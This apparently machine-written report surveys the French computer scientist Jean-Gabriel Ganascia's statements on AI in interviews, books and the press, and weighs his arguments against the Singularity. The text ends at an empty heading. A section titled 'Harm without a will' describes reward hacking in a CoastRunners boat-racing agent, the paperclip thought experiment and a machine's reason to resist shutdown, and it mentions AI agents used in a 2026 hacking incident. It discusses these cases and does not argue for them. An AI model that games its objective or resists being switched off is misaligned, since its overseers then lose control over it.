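# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on AI in the French media: France Culture, Le Monde and The Conversation

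## Who Ganascia is and where he has spoken

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a French computer scientist and philosopher, professor emeritus at Sorbonne University in Paris. He has worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1980s and has chaired or sat on several French committees that advise on the ethics of research and digital technology. Readers outside his field know him mainly for *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), which argues against the idea that machines are about to overtake humanity. He discussed AI in the French press in 2014 and on French radio in 2025. Because ChatGPT appeared between those dates, this report asks whether his views changed. It compares a long written interview, a newspaper page and a radio panel, which are not equally good guides to what he thinks.

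### Training, research and ethics posts

Ganascia trained as an engineer and a philosopher, according to We Make Future's *JEAN-GABRIEL GANASCIA*, a conference biography. He told La Réserve Magazine, in *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, that this double training lay behind his interest in AI. Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* dates his two theses, both at the University of Paris-Sud in Orsay, to 1983 and 1987. The first dealt with knowledge-based systems, which reason from facts and rules written by human experts. The second dealt with symbolic learning, in which a program works out explicit rules from examples. In both approaches, a person can read in the program why it reached its conclusion. The language models behind ChatGPT are neural networks, a rival approach that stores what has been learned as very large sets of numbers.

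In 1988, Ganascia became a professor at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, now part of Sorbonne University. He led a team on software agents and symbolic learning at the university's computer science laboratory, LIP6. CNRS's *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* lists text mining, the literary side of the digital humanities and "computational ethics" among his later subjects.

He explained computational ethics to Christine Froidevaux (2016) in *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique*, an interview for the bulletin of the French computing society. He said that Enlightenment philosophers who wanted a rational basis for morality judged an act either by its consequences or by whether it conformed to a law. Both approaches can produce conflicting commandments, as when the duty to tell the truth helps murderers commit their crime. When a program's rules contradict one another in a similar way, AI researchers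 use non-monotonic logics, which let the program withdraw a conclusion when an exception arises. Ganascia used these logics to model moral systems.

Ganascia became interested in the ethics of computing itself partly by accident. In 2002 he accepted an invitation to a conference on the ethics of science at the new library of Alexandria, and he admitted to Froidevaux that he went more for the trip than for the subject. At the time he believed that biologists, doctors, chemists and physicists had ethical problems, while computer scientists worked only for the good of all. He changed his mind while preparing the talk. By 2009 he had helped write a report on the ethics of information technology research, and the following year he and his co-authors joined the team behind a parallel report in calling for a standing committee. He became a member of that committee, the CERNA.

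Ganascia then joined COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre. The outgoing chair, Michèle Leduc, approached him because he was a computer scientist and she had noticed how many ethical questions in research, from data sharing to open access, now involved computing. The committee, founded in 1994, is purely advisory. It does not judge individual cases and stays out of scientific controversies, and Ganascia said it can influence others only through its arguments.

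Ganascia chaired COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee, from 2016 to 2021, though sources disagree about how long he held the post. CNRS dates his appointment to September 2016, and Polytechnique Insights gives his term as 2016 to 2021. *Jean-Gabriel GANASCIA (Comité d'éthique du CNRS)* (2023), a page dated 2 May 2023 from CESE, the assembly that represents French economic and social interests, still calls him president. So does *Jean-Gabriel GANASCIA*, a profile at SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. That title is almost certainly out of date. The committee's list of members on the CNRS ethics site names Christine Noiville as chair for the 2021–2025 mandate, and Ganascia describes himself as the former president in his November 2024 slides, *Limites éthiques du partage des données de la recherche* (2024). The CESE page links to his CNRS profile, which probably explains the mistake.

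The dates matter because a newspaper reader will weigh the chair of a national ethics committee differently from a professor with a book out. He was chair when Le Monde interviewed him in October 2020 and had left the post more than three years before France Culture invited him in February 2025. By then he chaired the ethics committee of France Travail, the public employment agency, and the steering committee of the CHEC, a programme on cultural policy for senior officials and people in business. aivancity's *Dr. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* also lists a seat on the digital ethics steering committee of France's national bioethics council.

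### Five terms

Journalists, and some researchers, use the following words loosely. Here they have fixed senses.

- *Singularity*: a supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change the human condition irreversibly. In the version that the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965, a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one again, until people can no longer follow.
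- *Weak AI*: systems that perform particular tasks, with no claim that they have a mind. A spam filter is one.
- *Strong AI*: in philosophy, a machine that really has a mind, such as a program that understands Chinese and does not merely produce the right Chinese sentences. In the press the phrase often means a machine that matches humans at everything.
- *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*: AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. An example would be one system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its research as well as the staff do.
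- *Superintelligence*: AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, for instance a system that outdid the best mathematicians and the best diplomats alike.

The American philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI", in its philosophical sense, to attack the idea. In his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. Notes in Chinese come in, he looks up which symbols to send back, and people outside take him for a fluent speaker. He understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. If Searle is right, a machine could perform well enough to count as AGI and still understand nothing. Superintelligence is a kind of machine, while the Singularity is an event in history, so a person can think such a machine possible and still reject the story of a sudden, irreversible break.

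Daniel Andler, a French philosopher, keeps to the contrast between specialised and general systems in a paper for the World Policy Conference. He writes that earlier AI produced many specialised algorithms that looked nothing like human intelligence, and that language models have revived the old dream of a machine that truly thinks. SCAI's announcement of the 2025 France Culture programme, *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), uses its terms much more loosely. The programme's title contrasts weak AI with strong AI, but the announcement's text uses general AI, strong AI and an autonomous superintelligence interchangeably. A guest who calls "strong AI" implausible on such a programme could be denying any of the three, and only the exact words would show which.

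### Three kinds of outlet

On a France Culture panel, the host chooses the questions, and other guests may lead a speaker to say things he would not have said alone. A recording preserves what he said, including qualifications an editor would cut, but spoken answers are often unfinished. The producers write the programme's title and announcement, so neither is evidence of what any guest argued.

A newspaper interview is tidier and further from the speaker's own words. The journalist picks the questions and trims the answers, and editors write the headline, often using a phrase from the conversation. Even a headline in quotation marks shows only which phrase the editors preferred. The body of the text shows what came before the phrase and how far the speaker qualified it.

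In a tribune, the French term for a signed opinion article in a newspaper, the author makes the argument in their own words, though the paper usually chooses the title. Academics also write the articles in The Conversation France, and staff journalists edit them. Its *Rapport d'impact 2025* (2025) counts 15,500 academic authors and 17 journalists. The site's editorial charter, quoted in its filing with the Journalism Trust Initiative, requires authors to declare any affiliation or funding that bears on the subject or might appear to. That information would be useful for someone with as many committee seats as Ganascia, and a radio host might not provide it.

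None of these formats involves peer review. In its guide for scientists who speak in public, CNRS (2025) likewise groups the press, radio, television and social networks together and leaves out scientific publications.

The table gives his main confirmed contributions. The two interviews with full texts are by Froidevaux and by Stéphan-Eloïse Gras, who questioned him together with the historian Milad Doueihi in *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*. The signed 2018 article appears in the contents of The UNESCO Courier (2018). The Le Monde entry is based on a listing on the COMETS site, CNRS's *Interview with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (Le Monde 24/10/20)* (2020).

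| Date | Outlet | Format | Subject | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2014 | La Vie des idées | Joint interview with Milad Doueihi | Intelligence, the history of AI, digital humanities | Full text |
| November 2016 | *1024*, bulletin of the Société informatique de France | Interview | Research ethics and COMETS | Full text |
| 2017 | Éditions du Seuil | Book | The Singularity as a myth | Catalogue record |
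| July–September 2018 | The UNESCO Courier | Signed article | Myth and reality in AI | Opening lines |
| 24–25 October 2020 | Le Monde | Interview | Limits on AI | Title and dates |
| 4 February 2025 (date of announcement) | France Culture | Panel with two other guests | Whether strong AI is plausible | Announcement |

A limited search found no other France Culture broadcast featuring Ganascia, and no opinion piece in Le Monde or article in The Conversation France under his name, though some may well exist. He also took part in *Debate*, a public discussion at IRCAM, the Paris music research institute. A France Culture producer moderated it, but it was a conference event rather than a programme.

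### The 2014 interview

La Vie des idées, an online review of books and ideas, published an interview of several pages with Ganascia and Doueihi about what the word "intelligence" has meant in computing. Doueihi, who held a chair in digital cultures at Université Laval in Quebec, began by saying that intelligence, as distinct from artificial intelligence, is one of the founding myths of computer science, and Ganascia replied with a historical account.

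Ganascia traced the name "artificial intelligence" to 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy joined Claude Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester to propose a summer school for the following year. He named the National Science Foundation as the sponsor, but the proposal went to the Rockefeller Foundation. In his view, the four wanted to study intelligence by artificial means, dividing it into separate aspects and having a machine reproduce each one, rather than to reproduce intelligence itself. The public soon took the name to mean the latter. Kazinform's *Artificial intelligence*, a repost of his 2018 article for The UNESCO Courier, also opens with the complaint that the term owes some of its success to a misunderstanding.

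Ganascia relies heavily on this distinction, but the founding document supports it only in part. McCarthy and his colleagues did write of separate aspects, but they conjectured that a machine could simulate *every* aspect of learning and any other feature of intelligence. Doing so would come close to rebuilding the whole. Ganascia was not quite consistent on the point himself. Asked a moment later how AI differs from cognitive science, he said that cognitive science studies cognition by artificial means, while AI only builds machines with certain abilities.

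He also called AI less ambitious than cybernetics, the science of control and communication that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, because AI looked for no general laws. He said that AI developed as both a scientific project and a fiction. Minsky loved science fiction, and McCarthy wrote a short story. Ganascia did not mean this as an insult, and he told Gras that the field's intelligence lay in having started without needing to define its central term.

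Ganascia discussed the wish to build a thinking machine and distinguished AGI researchers from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits. He said people confuse the two groups though their projects are very different, but he did not explain the difference. He pointed to the documentary *Plug and Pray*, which contrasts Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who took a stand on the military use of technology during the Vietnam War, with Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the Singularity.

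Ganascia then made the only remark in the interview that anticipates the 2017 book, in response to Kurzweil's claim to be repeating an argument of John von Neumann's about the exponential growth of technology. Ganascia replied that von Neumann had said only that technical capacities may grow exponentially, which does not imply that technology can surpass human beings. He cited no text. The usual source is a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, about accelerating progress that seemed to approach a "singularity" in human history. Ulam's recollection contains nothing about machines becoming cleverer than people. This supports Ganascia's account of what von Neumann said, though von Neumann's authority does not settle whether machines *could* surpass people.

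Ganascia made broad claims about digital culture. He said that the greatest human upheavals of the previous sixty years were all linked to AI, and that the internet *is* AI because hypertext grew out of an attempt to model human memory. Few computer scientists would accept so wide a definition, and it is hard to reconcile with the modest one he had just given. He was more careful about the digital humanities. He argued that scholars should not treat the computer simply as a tool for processing texts, nor copy the methods of the natural sciences, which gather many cases under one hypothesis. The humanities, in his view, study a particular case for what it exemplifies. He ended by saying that humanism began by building continuity with people of the past, and that digital humanism continues this work.

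Doueihi and Ganascia did not discuss AI as a danger, except in an exchange about war in which Doueihi brought up Wiener's refusal to work on military projects. Doueihi also called the autonomy of software a political and ethical question, but Ganascia did not take this up. Gras asked about cognitive science and the humanities and never about risk, so Ganascia's silence is weak evidence that he had no view on it.

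Ganascia told Froidevaux that he turned to ethics around 2002 partly out of irritation at the "false fears" that two computer scientists had stirred up with extravagant statements. Hans Moravec forecast that robots would succeed humanity, and Hugo de Garis forecast a world war over whether to build godlike machines. In 2016 Ganascia described a different kind of harm. He said American courts were sentencing people more severely when a questionnaire called the LSI-R rated them likely to reoffend. People from poor districts score worse because the police are more likely to have arrested them before, even if they had done nothing wrong. The harsher sentence then makes work harder to find, which makes a new offence more likely, so the prediction helps to cause the offence it predicted.

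His second example came from finance. Stock-market models learn from ordinary trading days, so they fail in a crisis, which is unlike anything they have learned from. In both cases the fault lay with people who trusted a statistical model where they had no reason to. He also saw ethical questions beyond misuse, and hoped COMETS would consider whether some research might have consequences so dangerous for humanity that no one should pursue it. He gave no example of such research.

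## The 2017 press round: the Singularity as a myth

Éditions du Seuil published *Le mythe de la Singularité* in 2017, after several well-known people had publicly warned about AI. In October 2014 Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. That December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the following month Bill Gates wrote that he too was worried about superintelligence. Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom had done much to shape the debate. Kurzweil, by then at Google, predicted the Singularity for 2045 and looked forward to it. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave no date, but his book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how a machine smarter than people might destroy them.

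Ganascia's answer runs to 135 pages in a popular science series. Jaron Lanier had already applied the word "myth" to the subject in *The Myth Of AI*, on the website Edge. In March 2017, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), by a French deputy and a senator, similarly called for AI that people control, find useful and see without mystery. Its annexes list Ganascia among the speakers.

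### Le Monde and other reviewers

In May 2017 the Belgian branch of Amnesty International gave its local groups a discussion sheet on the "real dangers" of AI. The text is *Intelligence artificielle* (Henne, 2017), a book review from Le Monde's literary supplement, Le Monde des Livres. It covers Ganascia's book and *Des robots et des hommes* by Laurence Devillers, also a computer science professor. Henne presented the two as going against a wave of alarming publications, and joked that readers might feel a little disappointed to come back to reality.

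She wrote that Ganascia and Devillers both think the worst effect of these pseudo-scientific myths is to distract from existing problems. Devillers was concerned about vulnerable people becoming attached to helper robots, the private data such robots would collect, and who is responsible for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Ganascia's complaint was more political. He thought the prophecies relieve people of their responsibilities, because a "single scenario presented as inevitable" leaves them nothing to decide.

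Henne reported Ganascia's case without contesting it, and other reviewers were at least as favourable. The neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari (2017), in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, was struck by Ganascia's parallel between the Singularity and the monotheistic religions, which both promise a better world. An essay in La Vie des idées (2018) credited the book with dispelling the fear that AI might escape human control. It also placed the book among the "more or less indignant or ironic" responses to transhumanism and argued that the movement had received too little properly philosophical analysis.

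### Computing power, will and the golem

Forecasts of the Singularity often start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over sixty years, that multiplies the number by about a billion. To predict the Singularity from this, a forecaster must assume that the growth will continue and that more computing power will eventually produce more intelligence than people have. According to Henne, Ganascia attacked both the forecasters' facts and their reasoning. His clearest statement in his own words is still the one from 2014, when he objected to the second assumption by saying that exponential growth in technical capacity does not imply that technology can surpass human beings.

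Leroux and Larivée (2025) also question the first assumption in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, an article that builds openly on Ganascia's book. Transistors cannot shrink forever. In 2022 the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law finished and, within days, the head of Intel declared it alive, though both had a commercial interest in their claims. These are good reasons to distrust a date extrapolated from a curve, but weaker reasons to think that machines will not surpass people, since better algorithms or more chips working in parallel could have the same effect as smaller transistors.

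The next premise is that a learning machine does not set its own rules or goals. The mathematician and politician Cédric Villani (2017), in *IA, grands espoirs et gigantesques questions*, described machine learning as the reconstruction of an unknown function that links data to a response. A program might learn from thousands of labelled photographs which moles are melanomas, but people choose the examples and decide what counts as a right answer. By Ganascia's distinction, such a program is autonomous in the engineer's sense, because it reaches its decision alone, but not in the philosopher's sense, because it does not give itself, in the words Henne quotes, "the rules and the ends of its behaviour". He held that the prophets move from the first sense to the second, and that nothing in current research justified doing so.

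Ganascia made the same point in *Le temps de l'IA est-il venu ?*, his article published alongside Villani's. He traced the fear to legends of artificial beings that rival humans, such as the golem, the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, and said that Hawking, Musk and Kurzweil had revived the idea. He added that since the late 1990s, designers have built machines whose reactions create the illusion that a consciousness animates them. He called this a kind of "computer animism", which may be one reason the old story seems newly plausible.

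After tracing the idea to legend and science fiction, Ganascia declined to discuss strong AI any further in that article. This is the least persuasive step in his argument. People told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, and the age of those stories was not evidence for or against the possibility of flight. The argument remains popular. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an October 2026 interview for Libération, the American machine learning pioneer called superintelligence a science-fiction term. Jordan was more careful than Ganascia in one respect, because he said that the concept was not absurd. He objected that far-fetched talk does harm once it becomes the dominant way of discussing AI.

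The charge of fatalism also fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom. Kurzweil does present the Singularity as where technology is heading whatever anyone does. Bostrom wrote about the danger in the hope that people would act to avoid it, which is hard to describe as inviting them to give up responsibility.

### The arsonist firemen

Ganascia was suspicious of technology leaders who warn about their own products. Leroux and Larivée credit his book with the image of the *pompier pyromane*, the fireman who starts fires and then wins praise for fighting them. According to Henne, he accused the large technology companies of *charité ensorcelée*, or "bewitched charity", in the book's conclusion. A company that warns of the dangers presents itself as benevolent. It also suggests that the technology is coming anyway, so the public had better hope that well-meaning people are in charge of it.

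Henne reports that he thought more than money was at stake, because he believed these companies were taking over the state's work in security, biometrics and health while claiming to do it better and more cheaply. Ganascia told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that his book had warned of this risk. He disliked the acronym GAFA, for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, because it suggests that rival firms are allied. But he believed that the large digital companies wanted to take over the core functions of sovereignty, including internal security, finance, justice and defence.

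He called the result a "new feudalism". Europeans, with Nazism and Stalinism in mind, had built their data protection authorities to restrain an all-powerful central state. In his view, they now faced several private powers and weak states. He wanted Europe to respond by strengthening and reorganising education and research, as its leaders had promised in 2000.

The accusation about motives fits Musk reasonably well. He warned about AI, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and then backed a company making brain implants so that people could keep up with machines. It does not fit Hawking, who had no AI company, or Kurzweil, who was not warning of a danger. Even Musk may have believed his warning and preferred to build the technology himself rather than leave it to others. A warning may also be correct even if the person giving it stands to gain from it. The claim about companies and states is stronger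 because it does not depend on these individuals' motives.

### The La Réserve interview

Michèle Wouters interviewed Ganascia for La Réserve Magazine, which a hotel group publishes, while he was chairing the CNRS ethics committee. She asked whether AI threatens human authenticity. He replied that AI is a scientific discipline that uses machines to simulate human intelligence, and that machines have only the intelligence people put into them.

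This explains where a machine's abilities come from, but not how far they go. A few answers later, Ganascia himself said that a machine can recognise millions of faces with 99 per cent precision, far better than any person. He was thinking about the police, and about cameras that could fine anyone who crossed the road in the wrong place. He said such a system might reduce accidents, but a society that adopted it without ethical debate could become a "living nightmare".

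Ganascia answered a question about brain implants in the same way. He doubted that they could work as Musk hoped, because human memory is spread through the brain, comes in several kinds and is more than stored information. But he said that if an implant did work, people should absolutely avoid it, since whoever controlled the device could insert or erase whatever he liked. When Wouters brought up the title of Ganascia's book, he dismissed the "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator" and said the realistic danger was political. Democratic states have territories and strict rules, he argued, while the digital world gives unlimited space and power to unaccountable forces. In each of these cases, the danger comes from a person or an organisation using a machine.

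The interview is less consistent about who will make the decisions. Early on, Ganascia wondered whether people could stay free to decide when faced with machines better informed and more experienced than they were, and he left the question open. At the end, when Wouters asked whether we would keep control, Ganascia said he was "convinced" that we always would, though he had given no argument for this in between. His closing answer makes most sense as a moral statement that people are free and therefore responsible for what they do with machines, and is much harder to defend as a prediction.

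He had described a way it could fail. In the interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he asked whether a computer's diagnosis would advise the doctor or bind him. If a doctor who overruled the machine risked penalties or a lawsuit from insurers or patients, he would follow it. In time he would lose the skill to do anything else, and his role would shrink to carrying out orders. Ganascia did not expect this to happen, and thought AI would mainly help doctors search the medical literature. But the example shows that people can keep the formal right to decide while losing the ability to use it, with no rebellion by the machine.

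### The UNESCO article

Ganascia's 2018 article in *The UNESCO Courier* closely reworks *Le temps de l'IA est-il venu ?* in English. Both versions tell the history of AI in six stages, from the early "prophets" to the revival after 2010, and sort the fears about AI into three kinds: the end of work, the loss of individual freedom, and the replacement of humanity by machines. In both, he answers that work is changing but not disappearing, and that freedom is safe as long as people stay vigilant about their privacy. He also argues that machines pose "no existential threat to humanity" because their autonomy is purely technical. They may confuse and mislead people, but they have no will of their own and serve the objectives people have given them.

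In the French text, Ganascia writes that strong AI is evidence of nothing except a fertile imagination. The English text adds "at least for now". It also includes a passage that has no equivalent in the French, in which he writes that machines are exceeding our cognitive faculties in most fields, and that computers can be used to analyse and reconstruct nearly every dimension of intelligence, except perhaps humour. A translator or editor may have contributed to either change.

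In their introduction to the English article, however, the editors say that Ganascia answers "no" to the question of whether machines are likely to become smarter than humans. In the body of the article, he comes close to saying that they already are in most respects, but he denies that a machine has a will. A reader who relied on the introduction would think he was making a claim about machines' ability, which the events of 2026 would make look much worse than what he wrote.

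### Harm without a will

AI safety researchers can accept nearly all of these premises and still reject the conclusion. Their argument, which Bostrom made in 2014 and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell has made since, starts from the point Ganascia found reassuring, that machines serve the objectives people give them. An objective is a simplified description of what people want, and a machine that pursues it very competently will sacrifice whatever the description leaves out if doing so helps. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips, which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips and the means of producing them. The system has no malice, needs no consciousness and never departs from its instructions. Russell adds that such a machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since a robot told to fetch the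 coffee cannot fetch it if it is off.

A harmless version of the problem was public before the book came out. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the program to win races, but they rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

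Some French computer scientists held similar views. In April's *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?*, a radio host quotes Gérard Berry's remark that the computer is dangerous because it is utterly stupid, not because it has acquired a consciousness. Berry too thought a computer could be dangerous without having a mind, though he was not describing a superintelligence.

The objection exposes a gap in Ganascia's reasoning. He argues that machines are no existential threat because they have no will of their own. This follows only if people can state their objectives correctly, or can notice and correct a mistake in time, and he argues for neither. The objection does not affect his other premises. Moore's law still proves nothing about intelligence, and machines may well have no minds. His claim that companies are taking power from states does not depend on this point.

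The safety argument also rests on a demanding premise, that a system will be able to act effectively across the whole world and will pursue one goal persistently enough to do great damage. In 2017 no system came near that. The boat could do no damage beyond its race, and a Go program could act only on the board. A defender of Ganascia could therefore say that his judgement was sound for the machines of the time. But this defence relies on the machines' limited abilities rather than their lack of a will. It is much weaker for systems that can act on the internet, as the OpenAI agents behind the hacking of summer 2026 could.

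Ganascia does not address the objection in either version of the article. His closest reply is his assurance to La Réserve Magazine that people will always keep the power to decide, which assumes what the safety researchers dispute. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was more careful in an interview in the same issue as Villani's article. He saw no scientific reason to expect machines to act out *The Matrix*, but he called AI an opportunity on condition that it stays under human control, whereas Ganascia treated that control as a fact.

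### Machine creativity and the proofs of 2026

Wouters also asked Ganascia whether machines can create. He answered that there is something magical about creation, a sensitivity and soulfulness that physics cannot begin to explain. He said machines would not start imagining things or writing great novels, but they could simulate parts of the creative process and so help people understand it. As an example, he described a jazz improvisation experiment in which his team began with a model, picked out the musical elements of the style and combined them according to fixed laws. Musicians who commented on the results found them interesting.

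His articles are more cautious. He wrote that AI still rests on its founders' conjecture, which nothing had yet proved or disproved. He took this conjecture to cover even scientific discovery and artistic creativity. In the French version, he also recalled that the American economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1958 that within ten years machines would be world chess champions, prove original theorems and compose music of real aesthetic value. Ganascia called such declarations rather ill-considered. They were wrong about the timing, since a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

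On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). In an ordinary complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded linear transformation of a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting used in quantum mechanics, similarly maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to the same article, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. In November, AI had helped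 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

The Hilbert space result is the better test because the model found the argument itself. Answering this kind of question with a counterexample requires an object that nobody had managed to construct. If "imagining things" means that, Ganascia was wrong to say machines would not do it. The proof also goes beyond his jazz experiment, where people had set the elements and the laws for combining them. It supports the conjecture he left open in the articles, at least for mathematical discovery. Villani had also left the question open in 2017. He asked whether AI would one day do science, and said that its results so far gave researchers no cause to worry but that this could change very quickly.

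Ganascia may instead have used "imagination" to mean the inner experience of having an idea. A proof, however good, is no evidence about whether Claude has that experience. It also doesn't show that Claude has a will, or that a sudden and irreversible Singularity is coming. His remark that machines owe their intelligence to people still holds, since people built the model and trained it on human work. But it now looks like a comment on where that intelligence came from, and it set no limit on what machines could find.

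The prediction about great novels is also unaffected. A proof checker can establish that a mathematical argument is valid, but readers have to judge whether a novel is great, and they may still disagree after decades. Ganascia accepted that kind of judgment for his own experiment when he cited the musicians' opinion of the jazz.

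## Le Monde, October 2020: limits on AI

Ganascia was in his fifth year as chair of COMETS when Le Monde interviewed him in October 2020. The CNRS Ethics Committee's *Interview with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* (2020) is a single entry with two dates, 24 and 25 October, a link to the newspaper and an English version of the title, but none of his answers. According to the title, future AI requires "a strong reflection on the limits to be imposed". It does not specify which uses should be limited or who should limit them, and an editor may have worded it. Evidence of what he wanted to limit in those years, and why, has to come from other texts: an earlier article in Le Monde, a column on the pandemic and material on a book he published in 2022.

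### Records that never lapse

The earlier article, by Laure Belot, appeared in Le Monde on 4 July 2017, the year of his book on the Singularity. Gènéthique's *Responding to the challenges of artificial intelligence imposes ethical reflection*, an English digest on a French bioethics news site, quotes his comments from it. His first concern was that devices that track people also keep what they record, so the data will follow people for life and they will have no control over it. He added that forgiveness and peace in a society depend partly on forgetting. Under French law, minor convictions are removed from criminal records after some years for a similar reason, but a copy in a private database may remain indefinitely.

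Ganascia also feared that people would hand their decisions to machines "under the pretext of efficiency", because doing so "avoids taking responsibility". An official who follows a score can blame it for the decision, like the doctor who dares not overrule a computer's diagnosis. People would be tempted to do this even with a very simple machine.

He was particularly worried about the American practice of sentencing people partly on a forecast of whether they will reoffend, which he had already criticised to Froidevaux, and about insurance, where he expected companies to assess individual risk on "perfectly discriminatory bases". Insurance spreads losses among people whose risks the company cannot tell apart. As the company gets better at predicting each customer's risk, each premium moves closer to that customer's own expected cost, and the people who most need cover pay the most. Insurers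 have long priced by some traits, such as a driver's accident record, so a workable limit would have to specify which data they may use. Gènéthique does not quote him proposing such a rule.

He was vague about who should act, saying only that conventional standards were "floundering" and that something had to change. France already had a rule against the kind of sentencing he described. Its 1978 data protection act forbids courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that are fully automated.

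Neither rule fully addresses his point about responsibility, because a clerk who signs whatever the machine proposes has formally made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

### Privacy in the pandemic

In May 2020 Ganascia wrote about two ethical questions that the pandemic had made urgent. On its *Experimentation* page, CNRS News introduces an opinion piece of his by asking whether ethics and scientific integrity are a luxury in such a crisis. In La Recherche, a science magazine where he had a regular ethics column, he defended contact-tracing apps.

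The French government was then preparing StopCovid, a voluntary app. Phones near each other would exchange identifiers by Bluetooth, and if one owner later tested positive, the app would warn the other. Critics feared for people's privacy. In the blog post *StopCovid*, the French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2020) quotes Ganascia's reply to these critics and disputes it.

Ganascia relied on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between an ethics of conviction, which puts principles first, and an ethics of responsibility, which looks to consequences. He associated the app's opponents with the ethics of conviction and called their position dogmatic. He wrote that they risked a new outbreak that could cause tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths, and that their fears had to be weighed, "in the present period", against everything else at stake.

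Bortzmeyer agreed that principles sometimes have to give way. But he objected that an argument from consequences needs an estimate of whether the measure would work, and Ganascia had not given one. Ganascia did not mention the shortage of tests in his column, although the app could not warn anyone until someone had tested positive. He also did not assess the app's strengths and weaknesses, which engineers had been debating in public for weeks.

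The early results supported his view. Three weeks after the June launch, the government reported 1.9 million downloads, in a population of about 67 million, and 14 warnings sent. The app can send a warning only if both people have it on their phones. If 3 per cent of people have it and people meet at random, it can register fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Ganascia could have replied that the app's opponents had helped keep the numbers low, but a forecast of its benefits should have allowed for opposition.

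The column makes it hard to describe Ganascia simply as an opponent of surveillance. It is hard to reconcile with his warning to Wouters about facial recognition, though a voluntary app for an emergency differs from a permanent system of automatic fines, and he may have had that difference in mind. Even so, his approach to StopCovid sets no fixed limit. Someone has to weigh privacy against the danger each time, and in this case he did so without checking how much protection the app would provide.

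### Less constrained, more deceived

Ganascia's *Servitudes virtuelles* came out in March 2022. The title recalls the sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, in which Étienne de La Boétie asked why people submit to a tyrant they could simply stop obeying. The press release, Seuil's *Servitudes virtuelles* (2022), opens with a sentence in which Ganascia writes that people are probably less constrained than before, but that others deceive them more and more, and that in an information society this deception is akin to counterfeit money. The comparison suggests that deception harms more than the person deceived, because once forged notes are common, shopkeepers start to distrust genuine ones too.

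The rest of the release is the publisher's copy. It says that AI techniques manipulate, without our knowledge, the streams of text, images and sound that influence our emotional, personal and working lives. It mentions close tracking and neurocognitive techniques for capturing desires, but does not describe any case in detail.

An experiment at Facebook, which is not one of Ganascia's examples, shows how such influence can work. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described it in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook's software already selected which of their friends' posts users saw. For one week in January 2012, in a study of 689,003 users, it also withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the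 users' own posts. People who had seen fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words, and slightly more negative ones.

Facebook chose what to leave out, without forcing these users to do anything or showing them a false statement. People under constraint usually know whom to resist, whereas these users knew of nothing to object to until the paper appeared two years later. The experiment is good evidence that a company can influence people unnoticed, but the effect was so small that it is poor evidence for the "considerable effects" that Ganascia attributes to deception. The EU's AI Act has since prohibited deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a change of one word in a thousand would probably not meet that test.

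Most of this is a change of emphasis. By 2017 Ganascia had already warned about private companies taking over the work of states, and about data that people could neither control nor escape. But his sentence on deception is hard to reconcile with his 2018 UNESCO article, which said that freedom was safe as long as people stayed vigilant about their privacy. Vigilance is little use against a deception that people don't notice. If he meant both statements, individual vigilance would no longer be enough, and someone else would have to help protect people's freedom.

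Roger-Pol Droit's *Vivre parmi les machines intelligentes*, a joint review of *Servitudes virtuelles* and another essay on digital life, called both books subtle and imaginative. Droit's own worry was that machines that watch over people from inside as well as outside might replace their inner life with a consciousness like a flat screen.

### What an ethics committee can do

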